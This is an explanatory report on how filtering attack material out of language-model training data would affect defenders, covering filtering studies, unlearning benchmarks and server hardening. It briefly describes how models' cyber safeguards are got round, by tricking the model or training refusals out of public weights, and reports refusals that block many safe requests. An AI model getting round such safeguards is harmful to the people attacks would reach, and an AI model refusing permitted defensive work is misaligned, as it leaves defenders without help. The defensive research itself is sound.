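# Defensive security tasks that need little knowledge of attacks

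## Defensive work, attack knowledge and models trained without it

Defensive cybersecurity is the work of protecting an organisation's computers, networks and data from people who would misuse them, and of limiting the damage when that fails. Defenders increasingly want help from language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. But some of the knowledge defenders need is dual-use, meaning that it also helps attackers. One response is to leave material about attacks out of the text a model learns from, so that the model is of little use to attackers. The model will then be less useful to defenders too. How much less depends on how much of their work requires knowledge of attacks.

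### What defensive staff do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of cybersecurity work, the NICE Framework, for employers and teachers. NIST's *Getting Started with the NICE Framework* sorts the work into 41 roles. Sixteen are in oversight and governance, which covers leading, directing and managing risk. Nine are in the design and development of secure systems, and seven are in implementation and operation, which covers installing, configuring and maintaining them. Another seven, in protection and defence, involve identifying and analysing threats to running systems and investigating incidents. The last two involve conducting national cybercrime investigations and handling digital evidence.

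Some defensive tasks need less knowledge of attacks than others. Suppose someone in a firm's governance team writes a rule that every laptop must encrypt its disk, and an administrator switches encryption on across the fleet and checks that it stays on. Both need to know that laptops get lost. If an alert later shows a laptop sending data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, the analyst who has to work out whether somebody has broken in needs some idea of what an intruder's traffic looks like.

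The role counts do not measure shares of the work, because a NICE role is not a job and one person in a small firm may fill several. The catalogue also keeps growing. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a governance role for supply chain risk and brought the number of task statements, each describing one activity, to 962.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, start out random. In pretraining, its developer runs an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The weights come to encode facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, a model can't learn to predict the text of thousands of discussions of password policy without encoding a good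 deal about password policy. A later and much shorter stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves with users, including which requests it declines.

In pretraining data filtering, the developer uses a classifier or keyword search to remove text about an unwanted topic, then pretrains the model on the rest. Most filters remove whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse such methods, states the strong version of the result, that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it.

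The case for filtering attack text out of training data is more convincing for facts than for skills. A model can't work out the factory password of a particular router by reasoning, but a model that reads code well may spot a kind of flaw that no one ever described to it. The AI company Anthropic did not deliberately train its model Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and its *System Card* (2026) attributes the model's considerable skill at them to general improvement. Skipping special training is a much weaker step than removing security text, so this doesn't show that the skill would survive a filter. It is still a reason not to assume that a filter on attack text prevents every ability it targets.

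Here, "offensive detail" means information that helps a reader carry out an attack, as opposed to knowledge of the attack's existence and how to stop it. An "attack-free model" is one whose developer filtered all offensive detail out of its training data. This is an idealisation, since real filters miss some.

### Four levels of attack knowledge

"Knowledge of attacks" is too broad a term to settle any questions, so the scale below splits it into four levels. The scale was made for this report and is not a standard in the field. The running example is password guessing, in which an outsider tries passwords on someone's account until one works.

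- Level 0: no attack knowledge. An administrator opens an account for each new employee, closes it on the day the employee leaves, and makes sure no two people share a login. She could do all of this without ever having heard that people guess passwords.
- Level 1: the attack's name and the measure that stops it. She knows that password guessing happens, and that long passwords, a cap on failed logins and a second proof of identity (a code on a phone, say) stop most of it. Such measures are security controls: settings, procedures or rules that reduce risk. She can look them up in official guidance on authentication, such as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), without asking how guessing works.
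- Level 2: how the attack works. Attackers rarely type guesses one by one. They reuse passwords that leaked from other websites, or they try a single common password on thousands of accounts, so that no account ever reaches its cap. An analyst who knows this looks for many accounts that each failed once.
- Level 3: how to carry it out. This means the choice of program, the lists to feed it, and the pacing that keeps the target's alarms quiet. A penetration tester, whom an organisation pays to attack its own systems and report what gave way, needs this.

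Malware analysts, penetration testers and detection engineers (who write the rules that trigger alerts) work at levels 2 and 3 every day. Here, "specialist" means a defender who does this kind of work.

A level describes what a task requires, regardless of the task's topic or who does it. Suppose the cap on failed logins keeps locking out the firm's own staff, and the administrator wonders whether she can raise it from five attempts to twenty. Answering that requires knowing how password guessing works, so the task is at level 2 even though her job is the same.

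The boundaries are also blurry, and probably no definition will fix that. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built a related four-step scale that measures how close a demonstration of a software flaw comes to being a usable attack. Three security experts graded the demonstrations using detailed instructions. Pairs of experts chose the same step only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale. Experts are unlikely to agree more often about levels of attack knowledge. Conclusions that rest on the coarse divide between levels 1 and 2 should therefore carry more weight than any that depend on the exact level of one task.

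### Narrow and wide filters

A narrow filter removes only level 3 material, such as attack tutorials and working attack code. A wide filter also removes level 2, including most descriptions of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. A model trained on narrowly filtered data could still explain why trying one password on a thousand accounts defeats a cap on failed logins, while one trained on widely filtered data could do little more than recommend the cap.

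ShayBenMoshe, who has a background in mathematics and cybersecurity research, proposed a wide filter in the forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training*. Developers would remove all CVE records, the public catalogue entries that each identify and briefly describe one known vulnerability. The filter would also cover whole classes of vulnerability, techniques for exploiting them, and security tools, including antivirus capabilities.

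ShayBenMoshe's list goes further than a wide filter as defined here because it would also exclude exploit mitigations, the protections that make flaws harder to exploit. One example is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict where to aim. Knowing that this protection exists and roughly what it stops is level 1 knowledge, so the proposal, taken literally, would remove some of what ordinary defenders use.

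The argument for removing so much is that the material is narrow and self-contained. Most legitimate uses don't involve it, so on this view a model would lose little else without it, and those who do need it, such as penetration testers and militaries, can train narrow models of their own. A commenter replied that a model with no security knowledge will write insecure code, and that users in a hurry will ignore any warning it gives. ShayBenMoshe partly agreed, saying that common vulnerabilities and the ways to avoid them should probably stay in the data, at least for models that complete code, but that mitigations can go because compilers and operating systems apply them without the programmer doing anything. That seems mostly right for programmers but less so for administrators, since somebody has to check that the operating system's protections are on.

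People already build narrow security models. *RedSage* (2026) describes one trained on standard defensive frameworks, penetration-testing write-ups, hacking techniques and sample attack inputs. For one part of its training text, *MiST* (2026) kept only the 2,995 of 7,916 security blog posts that bore directly on threats and attackers, and discarded general and purely defensive commentary. This is close to the opposite of filtering out attack content. Specialists could in principle use such models, so the proposal would not necessarily leave them without a suitable one.

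### Grading requests by what they contribute to an attack

A developer can instead leave the knowledge in the model and decide request by request what to answer. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose basing this decision on the request's technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. They had found three leading models that refused a request under one preamble but carried out the same actions under another.

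Their framework rates each request on five dimensions. Two bear on harm: how much of an attack the answer would perform, and how bad that attack could be. Two bear on defence: how much a defender would gain, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. The fifth, how much expertise the answer contains, affects both sides, since an expert answer can lift an unskilled attacker and an unskilled defender alike. The dimension closest to the present subject is the share of the attack, which they call offensive action contribution. It has four grades, and Linder and colleagues carry a single example through them:

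- Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack.
- Scanning it for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws in web applications, makes a minimal contribution.
- Scanning it and then writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for whatever turns up makes a meaningful one.
- Doing all that, then finding vulnerable machines on the internet and running the exploit against them, is full or near-full automation of an attack.

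These grades don't always match the levels of attack knowledge. To find an OWASP flaw in unfamiliar code, a model has to recognise how the flaw arises and what makes it exploitable, which is level 2 knowledge. A policy built on the framework could easily allow that request, but a wide filter would leave the model poorly equipped to carry it out. The two approaches agree on other requests. Tightening a cloud service's permissions to least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its work requires) looks like level 0 or 1 work, and Linder and colleagues rate its harm potential as negligible or none.

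Developers already grade requests in a similar way. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that grading is weak against an attacker who splits an attack into pieces that each look harmless. Splitting helps much less against a filtered model, because the model lacks the knowledge for some of the pieces, however the attacker asks for them.

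### Ignorance, refusal and knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks knowledge and a model that refuses to share it can look the same to a user, and people often confuse them. The two limitations differ in who can undo them.

A model can refuse cyber requests and still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed flagged cyber requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5, for vetted defenders, was the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. A company can therefore give people it trusts access to the knowledge, as Anthropic does for defenders through a verification programme for Claude Opus 5. Attackers can sometimes get access too, by tricking the model or, where the weights are public, by training the refusals away. Refusals can also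 block safe requests. Of the seven closed models (those with private weights) that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every unsafe request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

A model trained without attack knowledge cannot provide it, whether to a verified defender with an exemption or to someone who tries to trick the model. Developers can instead try to make a finished model forget the knowledge, although Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo this, while filtering the training data holds up better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete copy for trusted users.

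Users can tell when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The model may indicate the gap, or it may produce a fluent wrong answer, and a defender without level 2 knowledge would struggle to recognize the error.

A defender can also fill the gap for the length of a conversation by pasting a vendor's security notice into the prompt, which the model can read even if nothing like it was in the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models filtered for dangerous biology still used such information when the prompt contained it. The paper suggests that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. The test was an easy one, since the supplied text contained the answers to its multiple-choice questions. An analyst judging strange traffic has to do more than find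 an answer in a text.

### The two claims

The argument that defenders could accept filtering is that much defensive work stays at levels 0 and 1, so filtering disadvantages only a minority of them, the specialists.

The "therefore" needs separate support, because filtering could affect many defenders even if most tasks stay at the low levels. Most defenders might hit a level 2 question every week, as the administrator did with her login cap, or real filters might mistakenly remove level 1 material along with the rest. Defenders also depend on other people's knowledge. Somebody who understood password guessing wrote the guidance that the administrator follows, and if filtering slows that person down, everyone who relies on the guidance is slightly worse off. The width of the filter matters in each case, because a model trained with a narrow one could still answer all of these level 2 questions.

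## What models keep and lose when attack material is left out

Filtering attack material out of training data is worthwhile for defenders only if the model keeps the harmless knowledge closely related to it. Most of the evidence on this comes from biology and medicine, where researchers have pretrained models from scratch on filtered text. Cybersecurity researchers have mostly tried to suppress knowledge in models that were already trained, and their results are a poor guide to the effects of filtering.

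### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter to keep knowledge of biological threats out of their models. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous topics. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main collection, went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the remaining documents and discarded those it rated as likely to contain threat knowledge. The filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

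The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Some models learned from unfiltered text and others from text that had passed through both stages. For a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main collection. Guessing would score about 25% in every column below.

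| Training data | Threat knowledge, multiple choice | Threat knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Word list alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

In the test with hidden options, the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them, which makes it harder to get by on clues in the wording. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this test. Filtering lowered the models' scores by between one and two points on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, including law, history and the sciences.

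Ordinary biology is the harmless knowledge most at risk from such a filter, so O'Brien and colleagues also scored high-school and college biology separately. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor, but their statement that the models lost nothing on balance covers only abilities outside biology, so it doesn't settle whether they lost knowledge of ordinary biology. For a security filter, the equivalent of college biology would be system administration, which is the knowledge defenders care about.

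The filter also made many mistakes. On one labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the documents about threats, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about threats. Samples of the discarded text included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. These mistakes did little damage to the general scores, presumably because the web has plenty of other pages about oil and basketball. A security filter would probably discard pages on defensive topics, such as logging or file permissions, because they happen to mention an attack.

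None of this directly tests the loss of security knowledge. The researchers even used documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text their classifier should keep.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant drop in any of their tests of harmless abilities, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology.

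That result depends on the threshold for discarding a document. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the model mainly lost harmless knowledge of chemistry and biology. So closely related knowledge can survive a mild filter, but a stronger one removes it first.

The researchers also had trouble predicting which filter would work. The classifier that was most accurate on test documents written by a language model took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to double-check what a simpler classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way had slightly more dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A security filter that looks precise on labelled examples could likewise perform worse than expected on real data, and the developer would find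 out only after training a model.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtered models can still use dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on a research paper's abstract.

A filtered model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt is a weakness if the user is an attacker with a search engine. The researchers reduced this ability with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted topic. The treated models resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But a defender who pastes in a security notice relies on the same ability, so circuit breaking on attack topics would remove the easiest way to make up for gaps in a filtered model's training. If developers preserve the ability for defenders, attackers can use it too, at least unless the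 developers restrict who may supply such documents.

### Removing documents or removing words

The filters above keep or discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared this with removing individual tokens. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous subjects that would have required larger models to test.

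A token filter needs a classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then treat the flagged tokens in either of two ways:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged words, but training never adjusts its weights to predict them better.
- With removal, the developer also replaces each flagged word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

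Rathi and Radford measured how well the resulting models predicted text from each subject. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology than document filtering did. It could also remove much more medical knowledge. After document filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token removal, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Token filtering still slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but it did not affect other subjects.

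Security writing often puts an attack and its remedy on the same page, so this difference should matter a lot. Suppose a page explains that attackers try one common password on thousands of accounts, gives a command for doing so, and tells administrators to raise an alert when many accounts each record one failed login. A document filter has to remove or keep the whole page. If it removes the page, the model loses the advice about alerts, but if it keeps the page, the model may learn the command. A token filter could remove the command and keep the rest.

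This works well for a narrow filter, because commands and attack code usually stand apart from the text around them. It is harder for a wide filter, because the advice to look for many accounts with one failure each reveals most of how the attack works. To hide the mechanism completely, the filter would have to remove the advice too. Loss masking might reduce this problem, since the model could read the explanation while learning to predict the advice, but Rathi and Radford note that a model may learn something about the masked text that way.

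Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's decisions and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text. In security, the errors may be hard to avoid. The experts whom Saebo and colleagues asked to grade software attacks chose the same step only about half the time, and a classifier can't be much more consistent than the people who define its task. Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they still consider it safer than relying on current post-training safeguards.

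### How a filtered model behaves when it doesn't know

The medical models also give some idea of what a defender might see when asking a model about material left out of its training. Some answers were coherent but false. Others were obviously broken. One model explained that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

Developers can train a model to decline such questions, and Rathi and Radford found that this training worked better after token removal than after document filtering. Their token-removal models declined medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

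However, although the filtered models could recognise unfamiliar material, they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. If security models behave the same way, a developer could probably teach one to pass all questions about attacks to a specialist, but would struggle to teach it which of them it can safely answer. If an administrator asked whether to raise the limit on failed logins, the model might then refer them to a specialist every time, even when its training data contained the answer.

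### What the WMDP-Cyber scores measure

In cybersecurity, most published numbers come from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget or stop using some of its knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help an attacker. Researchers want the score to fall towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the score on an exam such as MMLU stays the same.

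A method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It sorts documents on the unwanted topic into groups and records the model's typical internal activity as it reads each group. When a user's question resembles one of the groups, the method shifts the model's activity away from that group's pattern. It doesn't alter the activity for other questions. On Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the WMDP-Cyber score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

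These numbers don't show that attack knowledge can be removed with little loss of other abilities. The knowledge is still in the weights, as Turani and colleagues say, and anyone who holds the weights can switch the method off. Unlearning also looks less damaging than filtering because Zephyr had already learned from whatever attack text was in its training data. That text may have taught it useful things about networks and operating systems, which a filtered model would not have had the chance to learn from it.

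MMLU is also too broad to detect the damage that would matter to a defender. It averages scores over 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a model that fell from 59% to random guessing in one subject would lose only 0.6 points overall. A drop of 0.85 points could therefore be a tiny loss in every subject or a serious loss in one.

WMDP-Cyber has the opposite problem, because some of its questions aren't about attacks. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate 128 sampled questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, and others are about compressing files or running a job in the background. Administrators constantly need the permissions command to secure servers, but a model that loses this knowledge gets a better safety score on the test.

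Easley and Farquhar worked out what score a well-behaved model should get. The model they studied, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its 58% on the 20 harmless ones, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

If this model answered all the harmless questions correctly, it would score about 37%. The right target for it was therefore somewhere in between, and a score of 25% would have been a sign of damage.

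The same calculation for Zephyr, starting from 43.10%, gives about 28%. Turani and colleagues lowered its score to 26.47%, which hints that their method also suppressed some harmless knowledge. This evidence is weak because the gap is small and the estimate depends on a sample of 128 questions.

Neither the fall in the score nor the count of 20 harmless questions measures how useful a model is to defenders. The fall in the score shows how many answers about attacks the model lost, but a defender may not have needed them. The count shows a flaw in the test and doesn't measure whether a model can complete a defensive task. A model that remembers the permissions command may still give the wrong people access to a file, while one that has forgotten it could look it up in the manual and do the job correctly.

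### Skipping cyber training

A developer can also leave attack text in the data but not train the model to carry out attacks. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The company ran five tests of the model's cyber capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attack and defence.

Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and worse than Claude Mythos 5, though the gap with Mythos 5 varied by skill. Opus 5 had improved at finding software vulnerabilities but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Finding a flaw takes level 2 knowledge and helps defenders fix it, while writing a working exploit takes level 3 knowledge. These results may suggest that a developer can teach a model to find flaws without teaching it to exploit them, but they don't establish it.

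Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests outside security, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the whole security gap between them. Exploiting a flaw may depend more on practice than finding one does. But the two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of skipping cyber training.

It is even weaker evidence about filtering, which is a much stronger step. Anthropic pretrained Opus 5 partly on public web text, which includes descriptions of vulnerabilities and working exploits unless a developer takes them out. The model's ability to find flaws may depend on that material, which a broad filter would remove, or on general skill with code, which might survive.

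### How much text a security filter would remove

The harm also depends on how much text a developer removes. If attack material is a small, separate part of the web, removing it does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge learned from a small subset of the training documents. Attack code fits this description fairly well, but explanations of how attacks work fit it less well because they appear throughout ordinary advice on programming and administration, such as why a website shouldn't trust what visitors type into a form.

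Collections assembled to train security models give a rough idea of how much security text is involved. The *RedSage* developers selected 28,637 documents from public sources (about 0.15 billion tokens) and added some 459,000 documents from trusted security sources (about 0.7 billion tokens). Together, these are about 0.15% as large as the text on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models. This figure excludes the security text that the *RedSage* developers extracted from ordinary web pages with a classifier, so it is a lower bound on security text's share of a training collection of that size, not an estimate of its share of the web.

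Alongside penetration-testing guides, the selection includes Linux manuals and short reference sheets for everyday commands. These are reasonable material for training a security model, but a developer filtering out attack material should keep them, since an administrator's assistant would be close to useless without Linux manuals. A classifier that recognises "security text" would remove them too, so the developer needs one that finds offensive detail within security text, which is a much finer distinction.

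How much text a filter removes may depend more on how strict the developer is than on how much attack text exists. O'Brien and colleagues built one version of their biology filter with both stages and a high threshold, and it removed only 0.94% of the main collection. The word list alone, aimed at the same knowledge, removed about nine times as much.

### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to filter attack text out of a model's pretraining data and then give the model defensive work. A search of preprints posted since September 2025 found no study that did this and tested configuration, policy writing or patching, though one may exist elsewhere. Recent projects such as *MiST* and *RedSage* add security text instead.

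The experiment would need at least four models, alike except for their training data:

- one trained on unfiltered text;
- one trained with a narrow filter;
- one trained with a wide filter;
- one from whose data the researchers remove random pages on programming and administration, as much text as the wide filter removes.

The last model separates the effect of losing attack knowledge from the effect of losing technical text in general. If it does as badly as the widely filtered model, the problem is the amount of technical text removed, and a more precise filter might solve it. All four models should train on the same number of tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did.

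Models being compared should also get the same practice with the task format, so that nobody mistakes unfamiliarity with the format for a lack of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on nearly 99,000 exam documents. Both gained about two points on the threat questions and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model did know less.

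The tests should be tasks with results that someone can check. A model could configure a server, and the researchers would compare the settings with a published baseline and check that the server still works. It could write access permissions for a program, and they would run the program and count the unused permissions. It could read a batch of vendors' notices and plan which machines to update first. Each task should include a few follow-up questions at level 2, such as whether to raise the login cap, because any harm from a wide filter should show up there.

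The researchers should run every task twice, once with reference documents in the prompt and once without. If a filtered model performs as well as an unfiltered one when given the documents, filtering leaves defenders with little extra work beyond supplying them. The researchers should also record how often each model is confidently wrong, since a few mistakes that leave a server open can have little effect on an average score.

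Multiple-choice questions would be a poor substitute. In the original version of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. *MiST* kept multiple-choice exercises out of its artificial training text because practice with the format alone can raise scores on such tests. It also checked its training data for overlap with the test questions. A filtering study would need the same check, since the unfiltered model might otherwise score higher because its training data included the answers.

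The main obstacle is the cost of training models good enough to do the work. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for all their pretraining, and the resulting models answered fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly, which makes them too weak to be trusted to configure a server. Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few documents the filter misses.

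A cheaper version would still be worth running. Researchers could train small models on the four sets of data and ask them for short written answers about settings, permissions and updates, at levels 0 and 1. If the widely filtered model did clearly worse than the one that lost random technical pages, the filter would be removing something that ordinary defenders need. If the two did equally well, the case for spending the money on larger models would be much stronger.

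## Secure configuration: hardening a server against a published baseline

A new server comes with hundreds of settings, and many of the defaults favour convenience over security. Hardening means changing these settings to leave fewer openings for attack. Few administrators work out the right values themselves, because they can follow a configuration baseline, which is a published list of recommended secure settings for a product.

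Two widely used families of baselines are the CIS Benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and the STIGs (Security Technical Implementation Guides), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. CIS offers more than 100 benchmarks, free for non-commercial use. Security experts, vendors and academics draft and test each one, and debate the recommendations until they agree. The people who develop a benchmark need to understand attacks, but an administrator who applies it, or a model that helps her, may need to understand much less.

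### One entry, field by field

Suppose the administrator is hardening a server that runs Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 (RHEL 9). One STIG entry, STIGAView's *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account*, requires her to block direct root logins over SSH. Root is the Linux account that can do anything on the machine, and SSH is the usual program for logging in to a server remotely. Staff instead log in under their own names and then take on root's powers.

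CIS recommends the same setting, and divides each of its recommendations into a description, rationale, impact, audit and remediation. The STIG has fewer headings and none for impact, but a support page from Red Hat covers the main one, which is that root can no longer log in. Arranged in CIS's five fields, the material looks like this:

| Field | Content for root logins over SSH | Attack knowledge |
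|---|---|---|
| Description | One setting, PermitRootLogin, controls whether root can log in over SSH | Level 0 |
| Rationale | Personal accounts show who did what, and the rule reduces direct attacks on root's password | Level 1 |
| Impact | People and scripts that log in as root lose access | Level 0 |
| Audit | Run a command that displays the setting; any value except "no" is a failure | Level 0 |
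| Remediation | Set the value to "no" and restart the SSH service | Level 0 |

Only the rationale concerns attacks, and some rationales give more detail about them than this one. The STIG for AlmaLinux 9, a close relative of RHEL 9, explains that root is a known default username, so an attacker who targets it already has the username and needs only the password (reproduced in STIG Viewer, 2024). That explanation contains a little level 2 knowledge, but the setting is the same, and an administrator could apply the setting just as well without reading it.

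The gap between what the authors and the user need to know is wider in CIS's entry on ICMP redirects, messages that tell a computer to send its traffic by a different route. An older version of the rationale, in Tenable's *7.2.2 Disable ICMP Redirect Acceptance*, explains that attackers could forge these messages to divert a machine's traffic and capture it. The authors had to know this to write the recommendation, but the administrator only has to set a few values to zero, as the newer entry in Tenable's *3.3.5 Ensure icmp redirects are not accepted* instructs.

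### How a crude filter could delete a baseline

A developer who filters attack text out of training data might remove baselines by accident, because their rationales mention attacks. A keyword search can flag even the blandest entries. For example, the CIS (2025) benchmark for Debian Linux 12 recommends disabling cramfs, a type of compressed file system, because an unneeded file system gives attackers more to target. The entry contains nothing that would help an attacker, but it and the next entry both end with a table of the same codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

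A word list for cyberattacks, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for biological threats, could flag a CIS Benchmark many times. Since CIS publishes each benchmark as one long document, a filter that used only the list would discard hundreds of harmless settings along with a few sentences about attacks. Filtering individual tokens could avoid most of this loss.

The damage would also be fairly easy to repair, because an administrator can paste the relevant baseline entry into the prompt. She would probably want to do that anyway, since baselines change and a model may have learned an old version. In 2026, for example, CIS replaced its first benchmark for Ubuntu 24.04 with version 2.0.0.

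### From choosing a baseline to watching for drift

The administrator first chooses a baseline that matches her product and version, then decides how strict to be. CIS offers two profiles, Level 1 and Level 2, called "basic" and "strict" here to avoid confusion with levels of attack knowledge. CIS intends the basic profile to be practical for most systems and the strict one for places where security is paramount.

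Most of what a strict profile adds can be logging. Tenable's *CIS Ubuntu Linux 24.04 LTS v1.0.0 L2 Server* lists the items that the strict profile added in the benchmark's first version, and 29 of the 50 titles concern audit logs. Ubuntu warns that more logging can slow a system down or use more storage. The administrator therefore has to decide whether her data is sensitive enough to justify a slower server, which takes no more than level 1 knowledge.

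Next she runs a scanner that compares the server with the baseline and lists the failures. Hardening rarely clears the whole list. In *Security Hardening Using FABRIC*, Paul and Alsmadi (2026) applied what they called full hardening to an Ubuntu server, which raised its score from the scanner OpenSCAP from 39.7 to only 71.8 out of 100. *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment* (2026) reports that a server passed 67.1% of basic CIS rules after hardening, up from 57.8%. Scanners can also miss problems. A user told Red Hat that the automated CIS profile for RHEL 8 lacked several checks, including the one for limiting who can use SSH.

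Someone must then decide which failures to fix and which to accept as exceptions. Many of these decisions depend on what the business needs. If a nightly backup script logs in as root, the administrator can give the script its own account or leave root logins enabled. She needs to know what the script does and how much work the change would take, but she doesn't need to know how attackers guess passwords to prefer the safer option.

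Applying the changes takes detailed knowledge of the product. On RHEL 10, SSH reads its configuration files in alphabetical order and uses the first value it finds for a setting. According to Tenable's *RHEL 10 must not permit direct logins to the root account*, the administrator must therefore put the new line in a file whose name sorts before Red Hat's own. For the network settings that block ICMP redirects, a later file overrides an earlier one. Even an expert in attacks could easily confuse the two rules and write the correct line in the wrong file, where it would have no effect.

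She should then test that everything still works, first by checking that she can log in under her own name before closing her current session, and then by running the backup. Red Hat's support page shows administrators who have lost root access how to set PermitRootLogin back to "yes". This restores access by undoing the hardening, so a model trained on such pages might suggest it too readily.

The last job, watching for drift, is continuous. Colleagues change settings, upgrades move them, and publishers revise their baselines. When the STIG for RHEL 9 changed in August 2026, the compliance software described in BigFix's *Updated DISA STIG Checklist for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9* (2026) needed one check added, one removed and 12 updated, out of 435. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), a study of hardening questions on Stack Exchange, describes administrators whose instructions stopped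 working after a migration, including one who asked where a setting had gone in RHEL 8.

### How well models do this work

In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) used language models for much of this cycle. They tested six models on servers running Rocky Linux 9, another close relative of RHEL 9, with a STIG as the baseline. For each failure in the scan, a model proposed a fix, and two other instances of the model reviewed its quality and safety. The model then ran the commands, and a scanner checked the result. The model had up to three attempts per failure. The researchers excluded changes to disk partitions, because a mistake could erase data or leave the server unable to start.

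The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fixed 110 of 150 failures (73%) on the server with the most to fix. It fixed 32 of 60 (53%) and 4 of 13 (31%) on the other two. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the first server needed more mechanical fixes, such as correcting file permissions and upgrading packages.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On the server with 150 failures, a model with 398 billion parameters fixed 25% of them, while one with 21 billion fixed 59%. Hamara and colleagues suspect that skill at running commands and gathering information about the server mattered more than knowledge from pretraining, though they did not test this separately. If they are right, that would be encouraging for attack-free models, since a filter is meant to remove knowledge without affecting such skills.

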